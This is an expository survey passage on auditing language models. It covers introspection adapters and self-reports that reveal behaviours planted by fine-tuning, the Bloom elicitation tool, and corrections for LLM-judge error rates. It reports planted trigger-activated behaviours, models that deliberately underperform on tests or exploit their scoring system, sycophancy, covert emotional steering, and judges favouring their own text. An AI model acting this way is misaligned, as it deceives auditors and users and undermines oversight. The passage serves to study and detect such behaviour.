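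Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspection Adapters* that models' ability to describe their own behaviour is unreliable. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) report in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that this ability is especially limited when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt. Auditors could use the most help with these behaviours.

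Models aren't good at describing their everyday habits either. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of their own behaviour, such as what they do when they can't meet all the constraints in a request. Their answers matched what they most often did in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random choices. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with people's ratings of the models' behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.09. People's ratings correlated with a model judge's ratings at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways an observer could see.

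*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the model that wrote them. If so, much of what a model writes about itself describes chatbots in general, and an auditor could get it from any chatbot.

### Privileged access

A model can report a true fact about itself without having examined itself. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o writes it, but the model probably got the sentence from its training data or prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore define introspection by comparing two models. A model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M1 then has privileged access, meaning knowledge that an outside observer of the same behaviour would lack.

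In their main experiment, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", which the model would continue with a word such as "Fuji", it had to name the second character of the word it would have written. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on up to 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, and tested both on new tasks. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

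A difference in general ability could produce such a gap, so the researchers also reversed the roles. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour made little difference after the first 10,000.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. The fine-tuned model predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself before fine-tuning.

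Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. They probably couldn't simulate a whole review in the internal steps before the first word.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. The paper tested whether models' judgements about grammar match the probabilities they assign to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

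For auditing, Binder and colleagues' result on sycophancy is probably the most important. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, did just as well, at 76.5%. Binder and colleagues also note that anyone who wants to know what a model does with a particular prompt can run the model on that prompt.

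### How an introspection adapter works

Shenoy and colleagues train models to describe what fine-tuning has taught them, and make no claim that the result is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. Their method has five steps:

1. They choose a base model, M, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and write descriptions of several hundred behaviours, such as downplaying fire safety risks.
2. For most behaviours, they instruct M to act as described, collect its answers, and have a judge remove those that don't show the behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of M on the rest. The copy is M_i, and the change to its weights is Δ_i.
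3. They write general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts, and pair them with a first-person description of each copy's behaviour.
4. They train one small add-on, the introspection adapter A, on all the copies together, so that each copy answers the questions with its own description.
5. They attach A to a fine-tuned model it has never seen and ask the same kinds of questions.

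Both A and Δ_i are LoRA adapters (low-rank adaptation), which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Training in step 4 minimises

$$\text{loss}(A) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(i,\,x,\,y)\,\in\,D} -\log p(y \mid x,\ \Delta_i,\ A)$$

Here x is a question and y is the correct answer, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". D is the set of examples, each consisting of a copy's number i, a question x and its answer y. |D| is the number of examples, so the formula gives the average loss. p is the probability that M gives the answer y when both Δ_i and A are attached. If p is 1%, the loss for that example is 4.6, and if p is 50%, it is 0.7. This training changes only A.

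The copies receive similar questions and share the same A, so only Δ_i provides information about which answer is right. Training therefore favours answers that depend on what each copy has learned. But A can also reduce its loss by learning which kinds of behaviour are common among the copies, and then it will tend to report those behaviours in models that don't have them.

Shenoy and colleagues add a second training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), to reduce such invented reports. They attach A to copies held back from the first stage, collect several reports, and have a judge score each for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then train A on pairs in which one report scored at least 7 and the other at least two points lower, making the better report more likely relative to the worse one. Other pairs contrast the correct description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. This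 stage raised the rate of correct reports, with larger gains on AuditBench and on models that combine a harmful behaviour with harmless distractions.

The method builds on Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They also train one LoRA adapter on many fine-tuned versions of a model, using questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and the known answers. According to Shenoy and colleagues, that adapter could report narrow behaviours like those in its training but didn't generalise to other kinds. They attribute their own better results to more varied training behaviours, the DPO stage and, in particular, larger models. With their adapter, Qwen3 models correctly reported new behaviours from familiar categories 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion.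 Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

### Tests on unfamiliar models

Behaviours from familiar categories are an easy test, so Shenoy and colleagues also used models that other researchers had built in different ways.

| Models | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models | Investigator finds the behaviour in 59% of audits | 53% with the next-best tool |
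| 9 models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | One of five guesses is correct in 57.8% of runs | – |
| 1 model that exploits flaws in the system that scored its answers | Admits 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that deliberately do badly on tests | 33.0% of answers report something like this | 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models |

The adapter's lead on AuditBench may be smaller than it looks. In Sheshadri and colleagues' revised results, text completion with batches of prompts scored 58%, one point below the adapter. They had retrained some of the models by then, so the adapter's score might also differ on the revised set. The adapter produced at least some correct reports on 50 of the 56 models, even without an investigator to follow them up.

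The reports can also be correct but incomplete. For the cipher models, they described compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models had never learned to produce it. For the model that exploits its scoring system, the reports covered many individual habits but not that it was trying to get high scores, so an auditor would have had to infer this common cause from the list.

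In another test, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on copies of a model that already had a hidden behaviour when it was copied. The adapter was not trained to report that behaviour, but did so in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning and 0% without an adapter. An auditor often faces this harder situation with a released chatbot. The chatbot's habits may come from any stage of its training, and the auditor may have no earlier version to compare it with.

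### Invented self-reports

Even after DPO, models with the adapter often report behaviours that they don't have but that appeared in the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues describe the false positive rate as high, especially for the original base model with the adapter attached.

The choice of training copies also affects what the adapter reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included copies that played helpful experts, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench models with harmful behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harm. If so, some of its success without those examples may come from a general tendency to report harm in fine-tuned models.

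Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B. Seven had a planted behaviour, and the eighth was a control without one. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and used a GPT model to judge the answers. A question counts as a hit if at least one of its answers describes the behaviour. This measure is generous, because if each answer independently had a 13% chance of describing the behaviour, about half of the questions would be hits.

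The results varied widely, even between similar behaviours. One model adds French phrases to its answer when the prompt contains some French, and another answers entirely in French after a rare code word. The adapter scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second. It also scored 100% on a model that formats answers like a computer terminal, but almost 0% on one that rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation.

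The two perfect scores may not show much generalisation. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the adapter's training set from the published code and found both behaviours in it, although they couldn't confirm that the released adapter had used the same settings. Changing only the technical settings used to train the French-phrases model reduced the adapter's score from nearly perfect to almost zero.

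When the adapter missed the behaviour, it usually confidently described something else rather than giving a harmless general answer. These false descriptions made up at least 99% of answers on the code-word and cooperation models, and 59% across all eight models.

Their alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new add-on for each target from the target's own fine-tuning data. They first record the target's internal activity on up to 500 prompts from that data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two gives a direction that represents the learned behaviour. They then train the add-on on general questions about the model, minimising

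$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_A\mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_S\mathcal{L}_S$$

The first term, L_CE, keeps the model from refusing to answer or drifting into other languages. L_A penalises the model when its activity doesn't point far enough in the direction of the behaviour while it answers. L_S stops the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French when asked whether it ever switches to French. The weights λ_A and λ_S are 1 and 10.

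SAR's hit rate averaged 66% and never fell below 10%, while the introspection adapter's averaged 39%. Of SAR's answers, 29% were invented, about half the introspection adapter's 59%. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used labels from six independent raters instead of the judge's, the difference was smaller, and the introspection adapter invented 1.3 to 1.7 times as many behaviours as SAR.

SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors rarely have. Auditors who have the data can read it themselves, so a report that only paraphrases the examples adds little. The most useful reports would describe what the model has learned beyond those examples. One model that had learned to slip a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes also gave dangerous advice more generally when a prompt mentioned the sea. With SAR, it reported adding "a dash of danger" to its replies. The judge found many such broad reports,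 but the raters agreed with it on only about 30% of them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether SAR's reports only reflect the training data. They trained a new add-on at five points during the fine-tuning of the code-word model. The hit rate was at most 8% at the two earliest points, when the model had hardly learned to switch to French, and jumped above 50% once it had. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model learned, though it covers only one behaviour.

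### Changes that nobody planted

In all these tests, someone chose a behaviour and then trained it into a model. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People had fine-tuned these for their own purposes, so any change in safety could be a side effect.

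Yoshida and colleagues gave the models and their base versions 1,523 safety test prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The change in a category is

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where e_c(M_i) is the average score of fine-tuned model i in category c and e_c(M_0) is the base model's average. If a base model averages 1.8 on fraud and the fine-tuned version averages 2.6, the change is +0.8, so the model has become riskier. The adapter has to report whether the model became safer, became riskier or stayed largely unchanged.

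They also redesigned the adapter. The standard version works from the same input as the fine-tuned weights and never processes the difference those weights make. Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) receives the base model's output and the change due to fine-tuning separately. The table shows how often each method got the direction right on models that weren't in its training data. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and doesn't produce text.

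| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

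Asking the models directly was less accurate than guessing at random, which would be right a third of the time. DAIA had the highest accuracy in every column, but on Gemma with new categories it beat always giving the same answer by less than one point. In a third setting, with familiar models and new categories, the probe had a higher average score than both adapters. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these labels alone don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters.

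A probe can't write a description, though, so they also tested written reports of 200 to 300 words. One model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of its base version and wrote ten reference reports. Another model scored the adapters' reports by how well they matched these references. Reports written with an adapter scored much higher than those written without one, and DAIA's scored highest in every case. But nobody seems to have checked the references against the answers, so if the model that wrote the references missed a change, an adapter that reported it would have lost points. Having people read a sample of the answers would show how often this happens.

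### The dispute over introspection

Yoshida and colleagues' probe results agree with a wider argument about introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals (privileged access), and the model must form a representation of its own state, such as "I got this answer by guessing". They add the second condition because everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including tasks nobody would call introspection, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

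Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well or better. When they created new labels that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

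In the second kind of experiment, from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. They sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a condition in which the prompt simply told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection in the new condition too. They still couldn't tell the two conditions apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual.

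Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied a task that a model cannot solve from the text alone. The model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers alter its internal activity during one of them, and it has to name that sentence. They compared the model's accuracy with that of a linear probe at different points in the training of OLMo 3 32B. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

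A model can therefore contain easily readable information and still be unable to report it. But the 89.6% score is less impressive than it looks, because a simple classifier can also find the location, and does better than chance even on untrained networks. The model's score also depended heavily on the set-up, dropping to 37.7% when the researchers altered a later layer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) shows that training small models on this task improves their performance. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that this improvement need not extend to explaining an answer or reporting a hidden behaviour.

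Both groups acknowledge that these results don't prove models can't introspect, and some researchers report evidence that they can. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success on one task doesn't easily carry over to another. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices according to the preferences of invented characters, without training it to report those preferences. Later in training, its reports became much more accurate, reaching 0.83 on the study's measure of faithfulness. Removing the new weights layer by layer affected this later version five to six layers earlier than a version with inaccurate reports. The two versions therefore differed internally as well as in their answers, which is the kind of internal evidence Singh and colleagues ask for.

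Whether a model can introspect also depends on the definition of introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) say a model shows minimal introspection when it correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote a creative text as introspection.

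By Binder and colleagues' definition, most correct reports from an introspection adapter wouldn't count as introspection, because another capable model could make the same reports after reading the training data. For example, a model that read thousands of examples of bad fire safety advice could describe that behaviour too. A report could count only if it described something that the data didn't reveal.

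Shenoy and colleagues have evidence that the adapter draws on information already inside the target. Adding even a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3 14B made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. One vector can't store descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the details must come from what the fine-tuned models have learned, though a probe depends on that too.

### Self-reports as leads

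An auditor often doesn't need to settle this dispute. Suppose the shop's chatbot, with an adapter attached, reports, "I accept late returns when a customer threatens to leave a bad review." The auditor removes the adapter and runs 100 conversations with such a threat and 100 without. If the chatbot accepts the return in 45 of the first group and 12 of the second, the results support the description, whether it came from introspection or a lucky guess.

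Before testing, a lead is more credible if the adapter rarely makes the same claim about other models. In Shenoy and colleagues' test, 33.0% of answers from the two models that deliberately did badly reported similar behaviour, compared with 15.8% from AuditBench models. If one model in ten has this fault and these rates hold more widely, a single such answer raises the probability from 10% to about 19%, so about four in five of these leads would still be false. That is enough to justify a quick test, but not to accuse a developer. Repeating the question helps less than it seems to, because an adapter that produces a false claim may produce it every time.

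The auditor can test the lead by attaching the same adapter to the base model and to a few unrelated fine-tuned versions. A claim that appears for all of them probably comes from the adapter. Attaching the adapter requires access to the weights, so an auditor who can only chat with the target has to rely on its ordinary self-reports. The correlation of 0.09 suggests that these are poor leads.

A test can also make a self-report look better than it is. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), before the audit, the target model answers questions about what it might overlook and what kind of pressure would make it misbehave. A model then uses the answers to plan the audit, and a judge checks whether the predicted failures occurred. An auditor who looks for the failures a report predicts will find more of them, even if the report is generic. Running some audits with another model's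 self-report would show whether the target's own report was any better.

An auditor can't test some claims by checking the model's outputs. If the chatbot reports that it accepts late returns because it wants customers to like it, the auditor can confirm that it accepts them, but the same conversations would fit many other motives. To accept the claim about the motive, the auditor would have to rely on the model's ability to introspect, and the evidence for that ability is too weak for an audit.

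If the adapter doesn't report a behaviour, that is also only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. With the adapter attached, six of the 56 AuditBench models never described their planted behaviour correctly. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, when the adapter missed a behaviour, it usually reported a different one confidently. An auditor who tests such a report and finds nothing has ruled out only the invented behaviour, and still has to look for the real one by other means.

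## Bloom: checking a model judge against human labels

An auditor who suspects a behaviour, whether from a self-report or a customer's complaint, still has to write test conversations, run them and count how often the behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates this work. Petri, the auditing agent, searches broadly for anything that looks wrong. Bloom measures one behaviour that somebody has already named, in four stages:

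1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's short description, along with any example transcripts, and writes a longer account of the behaviour and how it shows up.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and background instructions for the target.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation stops at a turn limit or once the behaviour has appeared.
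4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's psychotic or fantastical beliefs, Anthropic reported 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. One test model was instructed to become more and more cheerful. Its average score was about six points above the ordinary model's when other models played the user, but only about one point above when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to cite every rate with the configuration that produced it.

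The first stage also affects what Bloom measures. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* includes a ready-made, two-sentence description of an assistant that secretly wants users to become attached to it and subtly steers conversations towards a strong emotional connection. The description doesn't make clear whether saying "I'm glad you told me" would be an example of this behaviour. According to Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, a model writes the longer account of the behaviour, the scenarios and the judge's 1-to-10 scoring guide. If that guide gives ordinary warmth a 7, Bloom will report warmth as emotional manipulation.

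Researchers can read and edit all of these texts before the test. Human labellers should work from a definition the researcher has approved, because labellers who follow a bad definition could agree perfectly with the judge about the wrong behaviour.

### Models with instructed quirks

Nobody knows how often a released model flatters people, so Gupta and colleagues first tested Bloom on pairs of models that ought to differ. They took ten quirks from Anthropic's earlier work on auditing agents and produced them by instruction rather than training. For each quirk, Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 had 50 conversations with an instruction to show the quirk and 50 without it. The judge couldn't see the instruction.

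Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. Two of the rates rose from about 0%, to about 70% for defending the dignity of inanimate objects and about 44% for deferring to users who are wrong.

The tenth quirk was self-promotion. In the runs with example transcripts, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the instructed one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the two models really did promote themselves about equally often. This is plausible, but they concluded it after seeing the result. A judge that mistook every confident statement for self-promotion could also have produced two similar rates. To rule this out, people would have to label both sets of transcripts without knowing the judge's scores.

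The nine successes show that the scores respond to the behaviour, but not that the rates are right, since a judge that missed half of all cases would still have separated most of the pairs. The test was also fairly easy, because Bloom looked for the behaviour using the same description that was used to instruct the quirky model.

### Forty labelled transcripts

For the second check, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, which covered 12 behaviours and spanned the range of scores. Eleven models then scored the same transcripts as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions after looking at mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models.

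A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It ranks the transcripts once by the human scores and once by the judge's. If no scores are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Suppose a person and a judge score five transcripts:

| Transcript | Human score | Judge's score |
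|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 10 |

The rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1. But with Bloom's cut-off at 7, the person finds the behaviour in one transcript out of five, while the judge finds it in three.

Real judges also make errors mostly in one direction. In *RITE* (2026), people decided that an AI agent had solved its task in 89 of 100 runs, but the judge accepted only 69. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges that graded answers against a reference. Of the 36 that correlated strongly with human scores, nine failed a second test, which checked whether they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

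Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most at very low and very high scores. Gupta and colleagues consider these the most important parts of the range because they usually apply a cut-off. But transcripts near the cut-off can change the rate a lot, and the cut-off varies. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* used Bloom with a cut-off above 5. In Meridian Labs' version, the scoring guide treats 5 to 7 as one band, so a cut-off at 7 would split it.

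Forty transcripts also leave a wide margin of error. Fisher's approximation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.86}{1-0.86} = 1.29, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{40-3}} = 0.16$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives 0.57 to 0.86. With 400 transcripts, the interval around 0.86 would shrink to about 0.83 to 0.88. These intervals are a little too narrow, because the approximation is meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, and picking the best of 11 judges favours those that scored well by chance.

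The correlation also depends on which transcripts are chosen. Telling a 2 from a 9 is easier than telling a 2 from a 3, so a set spread across the whole range tends to give a higher correlation than a typical batch in which nearly everything scores low. About three transcripts per behaviour are also too few to show whether the judge works for any one behaviour. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) shows how much agreement can vary between judges and criteria. It compared three judges with clinicians' consensus on replies to users with psychosis, and agreement ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

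### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the kitchen appliance shop wants to know how often its chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't owe. A judge reads 1,500 conversations, and for the moment we can assume that people have correctly labelled all of them too:

| | Promise made | No promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 112 | 68 | 180 |
| Judge clears | 28 | 1,292 | 1,320 |
| Total | 140 | 1,360 | 1,500 |

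The judge and the labels agree on 1,404 conversations, or 93.6%. That sounds excellent, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 90.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people had flagged conversations independently, each at their actual rate. Here P_e is 12% × 9.3% plus 88% × 90.7%, or about 80.9%, so kappa is 0.66, compared with 0 for the judge that never flags anything.

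Whether 0.66 is good depends partly on how well people agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which measured whether models give in to users' arguments, two people who labelled the same answers had a kappa of only 0.395. The judge's kappa with each of them was between 0.405 and 0.469, so a poor result for the judge may come from an unclear definition. Bloom's comparison used a single set of human scores, so there is no measure of agreement between people to compare 0.66 with.

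Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors either. The shop's judge raises 68 false alarms and misses 28 cases, so its reported rate is 12% when the true rate is 9.3%. If the two numbers were swapped, kappa would be about the same, but the reported rate would be too low.

### Correcting the rate

In practice the shop would know the judge's verdicts on all 1,500 conversations but have human labels for only a few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity s, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity c, the share of other outputs it clears. If the true rate is θ, the judge flags a share

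$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the true cases it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

This judge overstates true rates below 20%, because it can mistakenly flag the many conversations without such promises, and understates true rates above 20%. If the chatbot made such promises in half of its conversations, the judge would report 42.5%.

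The corrected figure is uncertain because the shop has to estimate s and c from human labels. If it has labels for 100 conversations with the behaviour and 100 without, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so their rule for dividing the labels would put about 157 of the 200 on conversations without the behaviour. This would narrow the interval to about 4% to 14%.

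The shop could also ignore the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen conversations. At a true rate of 9.3%, this would give an interval about eight percentage points wide, narrower than either corrected interval. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, though on the easier AlpacaEval data the corrected judge did better than human labels alone. The shop's judge would also do better if it cleared 99% of innocent conversations instead of 95%. Even a judge that doesn't improve the estimate can help by finding conversations that people should read.

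### When the correction fails

The correction treats the human labels as correct. If the labellers are wrong or change their minds about what counts as an unowed refund, the formula still corrects the judge towards their labels.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled outputs as on the rest. Unlike some alternatives, it allows the behaviour to be more common in one set than in the other. But suppose the labelled cases were blatant ("You'll get your money back, I promise") while most cases in the logs are vague hints. If the judge catches only 40% of the cases in the logs instead of 80%, the true rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 20%, more than double the estimate.

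*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The correction can't help there, since a rate of zero fits both a harmless agent and a judge that misses everything. The paper also warns against mixing units, such as applying a judge's sensitivity for whole conversations to a rate per message.

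If the judge flags a smaller share of conversations than its false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. For the shop, a flagged share of 4% would give −1.3%. This can happen by chance when a behaviour is rare, but it can also mean that the error rates don't apply to these conversations.

Comparisons between models are even riskier, because a judge may make different errors on different models, for example by favouring models related to it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when auditors estimate a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Fiedler summarises a judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction. J is 0.75 for the shop's judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5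 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 makes any mistake in the error rates about 11 times larger. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected result put the weaker model ahead with high confidence.

Bloom's published comparison covers 16 models with one judge. A gap between 0% and 88% is probably too large for judge errors to explain, but a gap of ten percentage points could come from judge errors alone. Correcting for judge errors does not address scenarios that are unlike real use.

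### Choosing transcripts for people to label

When a behaviour is rare, a random sample of transcripts contains few cases of it. Auditors can find more by labelling a larger share of the transcripts the judge flagged than of those it cleared, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose the shop's labellers read 60 of the 180 flagged conversations and find 37 real cases, then read 140 of the 1,320 cleared ones and find 3. The unweighted sensitivity, 37 of 40 or 93%, is too high because the labellers read a third of the flagged conversations but only about a tenth of the cleared ones. Scaling up to the full groups gives about 111 real cases among the flagged conversations and 28 among the cleared ones, so sensitivity is about 80% and the true rate 9.3%. Without the weights, specificity would be 86% instead of 95%, and the correction formula would give a true rate of −3%.

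The three missed cases matter most. Because there are only three, the number of real cases among all the cleared conversations could be anywhere from about 6 to 80.

Within each group, it makes sense to label extra transcripts near the cut-off and ones on which two judges disagree. An auditor can also run the same judge several times and look for scores that change. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 often changed its scores, while Claude judges almost never did. But a stable score can still be wrong, and two judges can make the same mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Some labels should therefore go to random transcripts that both judges cleared. If the audit compares several targets, each needs its own share of the labels.

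*RITE* supports Dubois and colleagues' advice that people should label before they see the model's verdicts. Three people first labelled each run independently, and their majority agreed with the judge on 76 of 100 runs. When they saw the judge's verdicts and reasons, they accepted 84% of the verdicts. The judge may have pointed out things they had missed, or its reasons may simply have been persuasive. To estimate the judge's error rates, the shop should use the first set of labels and have someone else review the conversations where people changed their minds.

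## Self-preference and shared errors among models that judge models

A judge's error rates can differ from one target to another, and a common suspicion is that judges favour text they wrote themselves. But a judge can also be too lenient with a related model for other reasons, which need other remedies. Suppose a single model runs the kitchen appliance shop's chatbot, describes its behaviour and judges its conversations:

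| Problem | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge passes a vague answer from the chatbot but fails an equally vague one from another model | Equally bad answers from other models |
| Shared error | The chatbot and the judge have both learned that the law grants 60 days for any return, so the judge passes this answer whoever wrote it | The text of the law |
| Shared wording | The describer writes "transparent about deadlines" because the chatbot always mentions one. The judge reads the phrase the same way, but customers would expect the deadline to be correct | People who apply the description from its wording alone |

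Replacing the judge with another developer's model would end the self-preference. The new judge could still have learned the wrong return period, and it might read "transparent" just as loosely.

### Self-preference and answer quality

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between unlabelled pairs of summaries. When two models judged pairs containing one summary from each, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries added up to more than 1. If both had applied the same standard of quality, they would have given each summary the same probability, and the sum would have been 1.

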